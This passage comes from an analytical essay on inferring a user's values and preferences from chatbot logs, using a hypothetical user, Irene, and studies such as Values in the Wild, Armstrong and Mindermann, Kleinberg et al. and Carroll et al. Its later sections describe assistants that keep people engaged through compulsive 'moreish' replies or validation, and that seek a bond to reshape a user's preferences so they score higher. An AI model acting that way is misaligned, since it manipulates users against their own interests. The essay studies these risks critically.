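Anthropic's figure for companionship and roleplay, under 0.5% of Claude conversations, is low enough for classification errors to matter. There can't have been many false alarms in absolute terms, but the figure doesn't show how many of the counted conversations were misclassified or how many real ones were missed. The same caution applies to Sharma and colleagues' work on distorted beliefs and decisions, which used the same pipeline.

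### The user's values and the assistant's

Both Irene and her assistant express values that Thursday. The assistant's advice to step back suggests a concern for boundaries, while Irene's reply suggests loyalty. A researcher who analyses the text without separating the speakers could attribute the concern for boundaries to Irene, even though she rejected it.

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. They then used a model to make separate lists of the values expressed, with 3,307 for Claude and 2,483 for users. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide a response. This definition is much broader than one that counts only lasting standards by which someone judges many situations.

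The researchers mainly wanted to learn about Claude, and the catalogue shows how its values vary with the task. "Healthy boundaries", for example, came up disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice. There is less evidence about users. To protect their privacy, the researchers counted only the values users stated outright, but for Claude they also counted values implied by its choices. If someone says they want a family reunion to strengthen family bonds, the model records "family bonds". If they also compare the prices of a resort and a campsite, the model doesn't infer that they care about including poorer relatives. As a result, 54.9% of conversations had no recorded user values, while only 1.4% had none for Claude. The result for users also depends on the prompt's wording. A separate prompt in the same study, which also counted values that users strongly implied,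 found user values in 64.3% of conversations instead of 45.1%.

Authenticity was the users' most common value, appearing in 3.8% of conversations, followed by efficiency and clarity. It came up most often in writing marketing content, writing fiction and preparing material for career advancement, so many of these users probably wanted text that sounded authentic, which is different from wanting to be true to themselves. In one published example, a user asks for shorter titles for an online shop's artificial food, and the model lists clarity, conciseness and efficiency as the user's values. The user may want these qualities in a product title without caring much about them elsewhere. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what people ask for in a piece of work than of what guides their lives.

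The list of a user's values also doesn't record who raised each value first. Claude and the user expressed the same value in about a fifth of the supportive conversations in which the user expressed one, compared with 1.2% of those in which Claude strongly resisted the user. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the research, acknowledges that the results can't separate appropriate mirroring from sycophancy. The assistant can also influence the user. If it recommends honesty and Irene agrees, honesty may go on her list, although she might never have brought it up herself.

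The researchers checked the method on 80 conversations, and reviewers accepted 93.8% of the results for user values. This test is fairly lenient because the reviewers saw the model's answer and judged whether it covered what they would have written. Accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. The researchers also didn't measure how often reviewers agreed with one another.

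Privacy rules limited the analysis as well. Clio gave the researchers only group totals, so by default they could compare just two attributes at a time, such as users' values and Claude's values. To add a third, they had to draw a new sample and split it in advance. The results don't track individuals across conversations, so they can't show whether a person's values, such as loyalty, stay consistent from one day to the next.

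### From conversations to a person's values

By contrast, in their month-long study of 20 people, Yun and colleagues combined each person's conversations and had a model infer values that the person might never have stated. They instructed the chatbot, called Day, to act as a curious friend but did not instruct it to ask about values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages over 24 days. The participants, and then the model on their behalf, completed a questionnaire by rating 57 short descriptions, such as "It is important to them to care for nature", from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three descriptions measured each of 19 values.

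The model gave exactly the same rating as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people choosing ratings at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Some of this agreement may be possible without any information about the individual, since most people value kindness to those close to them more than power over others.

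Weighted kappa is a stricter measure. It is 0 when two sets of ratings agree no more than chance would produce given how often each rating occurs, and 1 when they agree perfectly. These are some of the results from Yun and colleagues:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
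| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| A stable society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Public image | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The results for freedom of thought show why the simpler percentages can mislead. The model's guesses were within one point about three-quarters of the time, yet its kappa was almost zero. This is probably because nearly everybody rated this value highly, so a high guess was usually close but didn't distinguish one person from another. An assistant that is supposed to respect Irene's values in particular needs to make those distinctions.

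Besides overrating self-direction and underrating tradition, the model often rated a value as unimportant when a participant hadn't mentioned it. One participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 on the grounds that the subject had never come up. The model also read too much into small details. It rated another participant's interest in wealth at 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, while he rated it 5. A third participant had described herself as embarrassed to exist, and the model inferred that avoiding public shame was very important to her. She rated it 3 and said she didn't really care what others thought.

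The model's indirect reasoning sometimes worked. It correctly gave one man a 5 for national stability by combining his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. But a researcher with only the logs couldn't have distinguished this success from the kebab error, because the model explained both fluently.

The five participants who preferred the model's profile to their own chose without knowing which was which, and some of them had reasons to doubt their questionnaire answers. For instance, a Korean participant thought she had picked middling ratings out of cultural habit. In another blind test, participants read answers to questions about wealth, community and topics they had chosen, and rated how much each answer sounded like them. On a scale from 0% to 100%, answers based on their chats averaged 77%, and answers based only on the 19 questionnaire scores averaged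 73%. Answers based on random values averaged 51%, and those based on a deliberately opposite personality averaged 35%. A month of conversation thus did little better than a short questionnaire. Even that small advantage may have come partly from style, because participants judged the opinions and the way of speaking together.

By the end, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values. Their agreement is weak evidence that the profiles were accurate, because the explanations changed some people's minds. The man who cared about a stable country seemed to accept the model's low score after reading its reasoning. He may have learned something about himself, or a confident explanation may have persuaded him to give up a value he held. A better design would let the model answer "no evidence" and would collect people's judgments before showing them the model's reasons.

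### Fiction, roleplay and objections

Irene's scene at sea could easily mislead a classifier. The heroine values freedom and abandons her family, so the classifier might attribute independence, or even a wish to escape, to Irene, who defended her sister that same night. Writers give characters values that suit the story. Irene's request shows that she wanted to read the scene, which is a preference, but not that she approves of what the heroine does.

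This matters most for companion apps, where much of the conversation is fiction. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts and 2,468 chatbot descriptions from Character.AI, where users create characters for themselves and others. Many users wanted intimate roleplay that resembled romantic fiction. A substantial number of the intimate characters involved violence or held power over the user, who might be cast as the character's assistant. It is more likely that these users enjoy a familiar kind of story than that many of them want a dangerous partner, just as readers of crime novels don't usually approve of murder, so taking the descriptions literally would probably be misleading. As Kieserman and colleagues point out, the descriptions also show only how creators wanted a character to behave, not what happened in the conversations.

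Separating fiction from sincere speech is difficult even with the full text. Huang and colleagues found it unclear whether Claude should be credited with religious devotion when it writes a prayer for someone. It is also unclear whether the person who asked for the prayer is devout, since they may be writing a play or helping a grandmother. The prompt used to identify users' values told the model to ignore text that users had pasted in for editing and hadn't written themselves, but it made no exception for fiction they wrote. Roleplay can also be automated. Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster of sexually explicit roleplay from automated accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt. In a simple count of conversations, this would have looked like widespread human desire.

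Roleplay is more informative when the user steps outside the story. A person who has played a mafia boss's assistant for an hour may stop and tell the chatbot never to insult her religion again. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how people challenge companions that make discriminatory remarks. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct a companion. The users' methods ranged from gentle persuasion to anger, and many had fond memories of the companion they were trying to change.

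An objection like this is better evidence of a value than a thumbs-up or a line of dialogue. The user brings up the standard herself and often gives a reason, so a researcher learns more than that she disliked an answer. Because she is contradicting the chatbot, she is unlikely to be repeating its opinion. She also interrupts a conversation she was enjoying, which suggests the matter is important to her.

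Objections have limits as evidence. Fan and colleagues recruited people who had posted publicly about their attempts, so users who did nothing or deleted the app are missing. Some users also explained a companion's prejudice as part of the role it was playing, and a person who thinks that way may tolerate a remark she would never accept from a friend. The lack of an objection is therefore weak evidence of approval. A single objection, like a single evening's conversation, also can't show that a user holds a lasting standard.

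Clio usually summarises a user's overall request. A summary of Irene's will mention the message to her sister and omit her defence of Marta. To find these moments, a researcher could instead prompt the model to identify any objections the user made to what the assistant said, and the grounds for them. Such objections are probably rare, so the researcher would need to read a sample of the flagged conversations, and some of the unflagged ones, before reporting how common they are.

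## Why behaviour does not fix what a person prefers

Suppose a researcher has solved the problems of sampling and sorting, knows exactly what Irene does every evening, and wants to infer what she prefers. Economists have a theory for making this inference.

### What consistent choices reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed revealed preference theory in 1938. Economists at the time explained people's purchases by utility, meaning how much people got out of what they bought, but nobody could measure utility directly. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first.

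Inferring preferences from choices requires the choices to be consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who picks X when Y is available must never pick Y when X is available. If Irene chooses the assistant over television on Monday and television over the assistant on Tuesday, she breaks the axiom, and the researcher cannot rank the two. She might also choose the assistant over television, television over a novel, and the novel over the assistant. No two of these choices contradict each other, but no ranking fits all three.

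In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out when a consumer could have made a set of purchases by maximising a continuous and increasing utility function. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the result in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, this is possible if and only if the data contain no revealed preference cycle with a strict relation in it. A relation is strict when the rejected basket would have cost less than the one the shopper bought. Suppose coffee costs €1 and cake €2, and Irene buys one coffee and two cakes for €5, although two coffees and one cake would have cost €4. The next week the prices swap, and she buys two coffees and one cake for €5, although her old basket would have cost €4. Each basket is now strictly revealed preferred to the other, which makes a cycle, so no increasing utility function can explain both purchases.

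If the data pass the test, the researcher may conclude that Irene behaves as if she were maximising something, and can predict some of her other choices. Many utility functions usually fit the same data, and the test doesn't show that any of them measures how well her life is going.

Irene's log is poorly suited to the test. A person who picks the same thing from the same options every night cannot contradict herself, so the log would pass whatever her reasons were. The theory also compares what a person chose with what she turned down, and the log doesn't record whether her alternative on Thursday was a film, a friend or an empty flat.

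Even when we know every option a person had, their choice can mislead us about what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who takes no dessert when the fruit basket holds a single apple, because taking the last one would be rude. If there were also an orange, she would take the apple. Her choices break the weak axiom, although there is nothing odd about what she wants. Irene may have only one friend who still answers the phone late at night, and may decide not to call her for much the same reason. If she had two such friends, she would call one of them. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a visitor stays when the host offers tea but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer changes what he thinks of the host. Someone might likewise enjoy using an assistant but close the app when it offers romantic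 roleplay.

### Commitment, habit and constraint

The economist Amartya Sen criticised the theory in several papers, including *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and "Rational Fools" (1977). *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) explains that the second paper separates three motives for a choice: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's distinction between the last two. If hearing about torture makes a person ill and she tries to stop it, she acts from sympathy. She acts from commitment if hearing about it leaves her feeling no worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act. People who act from commitment may choose something that makes them worse off.

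Suppose Irene would much rather talk to her sister Marta than to the assistant, but Marta starts work at five in the morning and Irene thinks it would be wrong to wake her. The log shows that Irene spent forty minutes with the assistant. If we treat that choice as a revealed preference, we would conclude that she prefers the assistant to Marta, but given Sen's distinction, it may instead be evidence of how much she cares about Marta.

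What people choose depends on what they expect to happen as well as on what they want. Shi and colleagues found that people who talked to a stranger felt much less judged than they had expected. If Irene avoids people because she overestimates how harshly they will judge her, her choice reflects both that mistake and a wish to be heard kindly. This is one argument against some economists' use of "preference" only to describe choice, which rules out any mismatch between the two. Hausman (2012) argues against this usage, quoting the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms.

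People's choices reflect their concern for others, their traditions and their moral ideas as well as their own good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, it therefore seems impossible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. Defining preference as choice is enough for a company that only wants to predict whether Irene will return tomorrow, but not for an alignment researcher who wants an assistant to serve her, because that definition removes the connection between what she chooses and what is good for her.

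Choices also reflect habit and constraint. Irene may open the app at ten because she did so yesterday, without comparing her options. She can also choose only from what is available to her at that hour. Her behaviour is easy to predict in both cases, but it does not establish that she would pick the assistant from a wider set of options.

### A want and a way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot show both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. If researchers already knew how people go wrong, they could work backwards from flawed behaviour to the underlying wants.

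They describe a person with two components. The first is a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1 according to how much the person wants it. The second is a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives the action the person takes in each situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with the behaviour if

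p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. This planner fits every reward function, so the behaviour rules none of them out.

A choice between the assistant and television is enough to illustrate this:

| Reward for talking | Reward for television | How Irene chooses | What she does |
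|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Talks |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | Talks |
| 0 | 0 | Talks at ten whatever the scores | Talks |

The second row reverses both the reward and the planner, so Irene dislikes the conversations and reliably does what she dislikes. The two reversals cancel, as two minus signs do, so her behaviour is the same. This holds for any planner and any reward.

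More data cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Older ambiguities in this kind of inference are milder. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best, and some uncertainties disappear once an observer has watched a perfectly rational person in enough different settings. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains however many settings the observer sees, and it can lead to poor decisions. Suppose an AI acts on Irene's behalf without assuming anything about how she chooses. Its regret is the gap between what it achieved and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits Irene's behaviour would make that regret at least half of the worst possible.

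The same reversal applies to the preference models that companies use in training, which predict raters' picks from the gap between two answers' scores. If engineers reversed the sign of every score and assumed that raters lean towards the lower-scoring answer, every prediction would stay the same, so no number of ratings could distinguish the two models. An assistant trained on the reversed scores would learn to write the answers people reject. Engineers avoid this by assuming that raters tend to pick what they like, which is sensible but doesn't come from the ratings.

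### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rule out a person who hates talking and always does what she hates, even though that explanation sounds contrived. They use a standard measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

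Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for Irene's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. Any planner and reward compatible with her behaviour can be turned into a program for it by adding an instruction to apply one to the other, which takes perhaps 20 bits. No compatible pair can therefore be shorter than 9,980 bits, because the resulting program would be shorter than 10,000. The empty explanation, in which Irene wants nothing and simply does what she does, takes 10,000 bits plus a few dozen to label them as a planner, which is within about 1% of the minimum.

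A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify Irene's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what somebody wants would have to include the size of such effects in different situations. It would also have to define what counts as an error, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers. If these details bring the realistic explanation to 12,000 bits, a researcher who prefers short programs will choose the empty one.

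The reversed explanation only adds two minus signs to the realistic one, bringing its length to perhaps 12,010 bits, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the empty and reversed explanations are about as simple as claimed, provided the programming language is reasonable, since a contrived language could make any explanation short. They argued, but did not prove, that the realistic explanation is longer. Their argument is persuasive, but this section relies little on it, because the reversed explanation would be a problem even if the realistic one were the shortest.

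Nobody seriously believes that Irene seeks out conversations she hates, but the theorem shows that this confidence comes from assumptions about people that we bring to her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as choosing well. They point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody is acting against their own interests. All the explanations compatible with Irene's behaviour predict the same actions and differ only in what they imply would be good for her, so a company can predict her behaviour very well and still be wrong about what is good for her.

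### Four explanations of the same habit

Several ordinary explanations also fit Irene's evenings, and they are harder to dismiss than the reversed one. She may enjoy the conversations, find it hard to stop, or have nobody else to talk to. Or the assistant may end every reply with a question, which she answers because ignoring a question feels rude. The last two explanations have little to do with what she thinks of the assistant.

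| Main reason for the habit | What she wants at ten | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | This conversation | She still talks to it when good company is available |
| Difficulty stopping | To stop after twenty minutes | She overruns the time she set, and leaves when the app suggests a break |
| Nobody else to talk to | A friend | She uses it far less in weeks when a friend is free |
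| Closing questions | To finish politely | Conversations shorten without the questions, but she opens the app as often |

Most of these observations require a change in Irene's situation, because a year of identical evenings would not separate the explanations. A week with a friend in the spare room might, but if the friend visits during a holiday, Irene may be talking less because she isn't tired from work. A company could avoid this problem by removing the closing questions for a randomly chosen half of users, since the two halves would otherwise be alike on average.

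The evidence is rarely conclusive, because a single observation can fit several explanations. If conversations get shorter without the closing questions, Irene may have felt obliged to answer them, or they may have helped her think. The researcher could then check whether people who stopped getting the questions were more or less satisfied afterwards. More than one explanation can also be true. Irene may have opened the app because nobody was free, enjoyed the first twenty minutes, and stayed for the next twenty because of the questions.

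### Opening the app and staying in it

A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a mathematical model of online platforms. They wrote it for feeds of posts and videos, but it also applies to conversation if we treat each message and reply as one item.

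The model divides a person into a reflective part and an impulsive part. The reflective part looks ahead when it decides whether to open the app. After each exchange, there is a probability p that the reply appealed to the impulsive part, in which case the person carries on automatically. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. An assistant that always closes with a question would presumably have a higher p than one that doesn't.

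The model has three more numbers. While the reflective part still has something to gain, each exchange is worth v to it on average. After each exchange, it still has something to gain with probability q, and otherwise it gains nothing more that evening. W is what the same few minutes would have been worth if spent on something else.

The reflective part gets something out of 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, and gains v − W from each. Once it has finished, the impulsive part prolongs the session by another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective part and cost it W each. The expected benefit S and the expected length T are therefore

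S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the person doesn't open the app, and both are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness p | Exchanges per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, sessions nearly double in length and lose nine-tenths of their benefit. If each exchange takes two minutes, Irene talks for 38 minutes at p = 0.9, when she wanted to talk for 20. Her longer sessions look like a success for the company until p passes about 0.91, when her reflective part decides that starting is no longer worth it and she quits. In this example, the company gets the longest sessions when the user gains nothing from them.

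Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. Suppose p is zero and the assistant improves, so that Irene has more to gain from talking and q rises to about 0.947. The benefit is now 19 instead of 1, but the company records the same average length of 19 exchanges in both cases.

Moreishness isn't always bad either. A warmer tone might make conversations both more worthwhile and harder to leave. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the benefit climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero at about p = 0.95. Session length rises throughout, from 10 exchanges to more than 29. A company that began with a cold assistant would at first be right to treat longer conversations as a sign of progress, but it would be wrong to do so after p passed 0.68, when conversations would still be getting longer but the benefit would be falling.

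Session length can mislead even when people have no impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the content with the longest sessions isn't the most beneficial, either it is more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of videos that could have been one short one. An assistant that takes ten exchanges to give advice it could have given in three would have the second fault. They also showed that session length is a good guide to benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Those conditions might hold for an assistant that only converts units, but they are unlikely to hold for one that people confide in.

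### When there is little else to do

A low W, the value of the alternative, can also represent an empty evening. Suppose two people never overrun, so p is zero. For the first, an exchange with the assistant is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1. For the second, an exchange is worth 1.2 and the alternative is worth 0.2, because she has nobody to call and nothing she wants to do. Each exchange is worth 1 more than the alternative to both people, and both stay for ten exchanges, so their logs are identical. A researcher who used time spent to measure how good the conversations are would give both people's conversations the same score.

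If each of them can now spend an evening with a friend, worth 1.5 for the same few minutes, the second person stops using the assistant and the first carries on. The second person's log accurately showed that she preferred the assistant to the alternatives she had at the time. The only mistake would be to conclude from it that she preferred the assistant to friends.

People with poor alternatives are also the ones who stay when a product becomes harder to leave. With v = 2 and q = 0.9 as before, a person opens the app at p = 0 if her alternative is worth less than 2. At p = 0.9 she opens it only if her alternative is worth less than about 1.05, because she loses more by overrunning when she has something better to do. People whose alternatives fall between those values stop using the app. The remaining users talk for almost twice as long, so the average session gets longer even though the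 product has lost the people with better alternatives. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the number of users as well as session length.

### What it costs to steer the system

If Irene dislikes how the assistant talks, she can close the app, ignore its questions or give a thumbs-down, and a system that learns from her might change. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) asks how much this demands of users when the system is trying to maximise engagement. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delays their progress.

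In his model the reflective part decides whether to engage at all, and the impulsive part determines for how long. Suppose the chatbot has a validating style and a challenging style. Everyone talks for longer with the validating style, but Irene would get more out of the challenging one. To obtain it she has to refuse the validating style often enough for the system to notice, and she gives up whatever that conversation would have been worth. In the hard case, where other people's habits have already made validation the default, refusing pays off only if she looks far enough ahead:

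horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is what she gets from a challenging conversation and r(a) is what she gets from a validating one. If r(b) is 10 and r(a) is 8, she will refuse validation only if she plans over more than five conversations. If r(a) is 9, she must plan over more than ten, because she gives up more with each refusal and gains less from it. If she doesn't plan that far ahead, she will accept validation every time, as someone who really prefers it would.

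Users can steer a system more easily when objecting takes little effort. Suppose validating conversations last twice as long as challenging ones, and the app adds a "less of this" button that takes Irene 1 unit of effort to use. In the example with values of 10 and 8, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button lets her tell the system what she wants without leaving a conversation she still values.

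This complicates the use of logs as evidence. Short-sighted users seem to prefer whatever is most tempting. Far-sighted users refuse things they would have mildly enjoyed, so a researcher who takes their refusals literally will underestimate how much they like those things. However, the model is theoretical, and it assumes that users know what benefits them and that the system knows their strategies. Irene may not know that closing the app early affects later conversations, in which case she isn't steering them.

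### How far other evidence helps

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that researchers can test assumptions about human error. They can study people whose goals are known, such as players paid to win a game, measure their mistakes, and allow for similar mistakes elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. They also call one early attempt to learn the planner itself promising.

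This improves on assuming that everyone chooses well, but it has two limits. To know the players' goals, the researcher has to assume, reasonably, that paid players want to win. The method also works only if errors carry over from one setting to another. If a bias can differ between chocolate and wine, the mistakes people make in a board game may be a poor guide to the ones they make when they are lonely.

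Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tests closer to the behaviour. A company can ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they actually spend. If Irene wants ten exchanges and has nineteen, then p/(1 − p) is 9 and p is 0.9. Session lengths alone could not have provided this number. The company can also insert a break. A person who still has something to gain will carry on afterwards, but one who was only hooked will often leave. Autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, should have the opposite effect. If it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

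The other reply is that several kinds of evidence together can narrow the possibilities. Suppose a researcher starts by treating the four explanations of Irene's habit as equally likely to be the main one. She then learns that Irene talks much less when a friend is free, and that removing the closing questions makes little difference. The likelihoods below are invented, but they show how the evidence accumulates:

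| Main reason | Chance of less use when a friend is free | Chance of little change without questions | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Difficulty stopping | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Nobody else to talk to | 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% |
| Closing questions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |

Two observations have made one explanation clearly the most likely and nearly ruled out another. This reply largely succeeds for practical purposes, because a company that learned this much would have good reason not to treat Irene's forty minutes as a sign that she wants more of the same.

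The calculation still depends on what the researcher left out of the table. The researcher could add a fifth Irene, who longs for solitude and always does the opposite of what she wants, and assign her the same likelihoods as the third. No observation of her behaviour would then distinguish the two. Asking her wouldn't help either, because an answer can be treated as more behaviour, and a thoroughly reversed person would also give reversed answers. A survey answer is informative only if we already assume that people usually know roughly what they want and say so. Nearly everyone shares this modest assumption, and it is enough to exclude the fifth Irene.

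Irene planned to stop after twenty minutes but stayed for forty, and her behaviour alone doesn't show which she preferred. Kleinberg and colleagues settle this in advance by counting only the preferences of a person's reflective part as the person's own. Someone who thinks Irene plans her evenings too strictly could accept every measurement and still regard the extra twenty minutes as the best part of her day.

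## How relationships with AI change the preferences they reveal

Suppose Irene has been talking to her assistant for a year. In a survey at the start, she said she wanted more friends. When she takes the survey again, she says she has enough friends and likes the assistant's company best. The methods for inferring her preferences from her behaviour all rely on the assumption that those preferences stay the same while researchers study them. If the conversations have changed what she wants, they have also changed the standard by which she judges them. Whether they were good for her may then depend on whether we use her earlier preferences or her current ones.

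### Earlier and later preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put this problem in mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models use one fixed reward function per person to score actions. In Carroll and colleagues' model, an action's score in a given situation also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and which the AI's actions can alter. The same action can therefore score well under one θ and badly under another. If no way of behaving is best under every θ the person could reach, they call the situation normatively ambiguous.

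For example, suppose that each week for ten weeks an assistant can leave Irene alone, help her find company, or seek a bond with her by acting as if it wanted her friendship. One week of bond-seeking changes her for good. These are her invented scores for a week of each:

| What the assistant does | Irene before the change | Irene after it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 1 | 0 |
| Helps her find company | 3 | 1 |
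| Seeks a bond | −2 | 4 |

The total over H weeks depends on whose scores count. Three obvious choices are

real-time: Σ R(s, a; θₜ)

final: Σ R(s, a; θ_H)

initial: Σ R(s, a; θ₀)

where θₜ is Irene's state of mind in week t, θ_H is her state of mind at the end and θ₀ is her state of mind at the start. If the assistant does the same thing every week, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Left alone | Helped to find company | Bond-seeking |
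|---|---|---|---|
| Irene in each week (real-time) | 10 | 30 | 34 |
| Irene at the end (final) | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Irene at the start (initial) | 10 | 30 | −20 |

Under the real-time rule, the assistant loses points in one bad week and makes them up in the other nine. Over n weeks, bond-seeking earns 4n − 6 and helping earns 3n, so an assistant that plans more than six weeks ahead scores higher by changing her. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for a simple setting with two states of mind and a change that cannot be undone. If the average score a person can reach after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time scores and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

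Counting only the initial scores would protect Irene, but it can trap other people. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The rule doesn't always prevent change, either. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed only his initial wishes would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though he hated it.

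They compare eight rules in all, and each has a serious cost:

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Pays the AI to make people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Freezes old preferences and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them change for the better |
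| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, with the future ignored | Makes the AI less capable and still allows quick forms of influence |
| Privileged | One standard, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every state of mind the person could reach, each compared with having no AI | May permit only doing nothing |

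The last rule works well in Irene's case. Helping her find company scores higher than leaving her alone, by 30 to 10 on her old scores and 10 to 0 on her new ones, so both versions of her would accept it. Bond-seeking every week fails because the earlier Irene would be worse off. But if helping her weren't an option, no plan with even one bond-seeking week would pass, and the assistant would have to leave her alone.

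An assistant that looked only one week ahead would never start seeking a bond with Irene, but planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix because it can encourage tactics like clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click at once and makes people trust the site less later, so a system may avoid it only if it plans far enough ahead to count that loss. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

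The numbers also don't show whether a change is welcome. If the bond-seeking assistant were a piano teacher, the same table would describe a child who hates the first week of practice and then falls in love with music, and few parents would object. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that changing the story behind an example, but not its mathematics, can make objectionable influence look desirable. We need to know how the change came about to distinguish the assistant from the piano teacher.

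### Wanting what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined preferences that shift to fit what a person can get, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. For Elster, the shift happens without the person's control or notice, unlike a Stoic's deliberate effort to want less.

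Irene may now be content because her preferences have adapted to the options she has. In the earlier examples, a person with nobody to call still wanted a friend and chose the assistant as the best available option. If Irene's preferences have adapted, she no longer feels that want, so even an honest survey answer won't reveal it.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum examined the political side of this problem, drawing on the lives of women in India who had come to see violence at home or lower pay as normal for women. A government that considered only satisfaction would do least for the people who had learned to expect least. Nussbaum proposed judging societies by a list of things that everyone should have a real opportunity to do, including forming ties with others. This is close to Carroll and colleagues' privileged standard and has the same drawback, that somebody has to write the list. But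 it requires only that Irene have the opportunity for friendship, so she could still turn it down.

Adapting isn't always a mistake. A dancer who ruins a knee and comes to love choreography has adjusted to what is possible, and it would be odd to tell her she has been fooled. In 2009 the philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences of this kind because the person endorses them on reflection.

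Elster suggested that reversibility can help distinguish adaptation from learning. If Irene stopped wanting friends because she had none, she should want them again once she has some. If she instead learned which kind of company she liked by trying both, her preference should persist when her circumstances change. The test also exposes a weakness in the natural-shifts rule. Without the assistant, Irene might have resigned herself to a year of evenings alone, and the rule would make that resignation the standard for judging the assistant.

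### Liking less and wanting more

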